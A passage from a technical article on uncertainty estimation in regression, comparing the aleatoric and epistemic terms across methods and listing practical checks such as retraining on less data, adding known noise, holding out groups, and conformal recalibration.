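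Wizgall and colleagues studied the regression counterpart. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated outputs from known distributions over functions, so they could compute the correct uncertainties. The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two computed terms was 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for dropout, so in regression these methods' terms are about as correlated as they should be. By this evidence, *HybridFlow* (2025), which compares the terms on three regression datasets, is wrong to treat a correlation near zero as the goal.

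Either term can be inaccurate even when the correlation between them is realistic. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric term and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic term. Every method's epistemic term followed the posterior variance more closely than the full reducible error, which includes the predictor's systematic error.

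### Checks to run

A practitioner can test the terms on a particular problem without knowing the true function.

1. **Reduce the data.** Retrain on a random quarter of the records. The aleatoric term should stay about the same on average and the epistemic term should rise, by a factor of four in the straight-line example. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller sets, because otherwise underfitting raised the aleatoric term.
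2. **Add known noise.** Add random noise of variance v to the training outputs and retrain. The aleatoric term should rise by v. The epistemic term may rise too, and near the data it should do so roughly in proportion to the total noise variance.
3. **Hold out whole groups.** Leave out one hospital, instrument or season at a time, and measure coverage and error on it. A random validation split hides these differences. The held-out groups are also the best data for fitting two scale factors, because they are more likely to contain high epistemic terms.
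4. **Repeat measurements at the same input.** As described earlier, the differences between paired readings give the noise variance, and the products of their errors give the squared error of the mean. Comparing these with the two terms tests the split directly.

The fourth check can also test the advice of Jiménez and colleagues to treat the epistemic term as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. That advice fails for the poorly fitted samplers described earlier and for their Gaussian process on the taxi data. The Gaussian process's average epistemic term was 0.064, five times the reference variance of 0.013. Its estimated noise variance was 1.03, compared with a reference of about 0.12, so it evidently fitted poorly too. The reference leaves out bias, so exceeding it does not prove that a particular estimate is too high. But a user should compare the epistemic term with measured errors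 before treating it as a lower bound.

Labelled samples from the new setting are the most useful check, and even a few help. If a model's 90 per cent intervals contain only 12 of 20 new outcomes, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same outcomes can recalibrate the intervals by ordinary conformal prediction, which needs no density ratio and doesn't assume that f or the noise stayed the same. Nine outcomes are enough for a finite 90 per cent interval, but its actual coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 99 outcomes, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points. The samples must be a random selection of the cases the model will face, and the calibration lasts only until the setting changes again.
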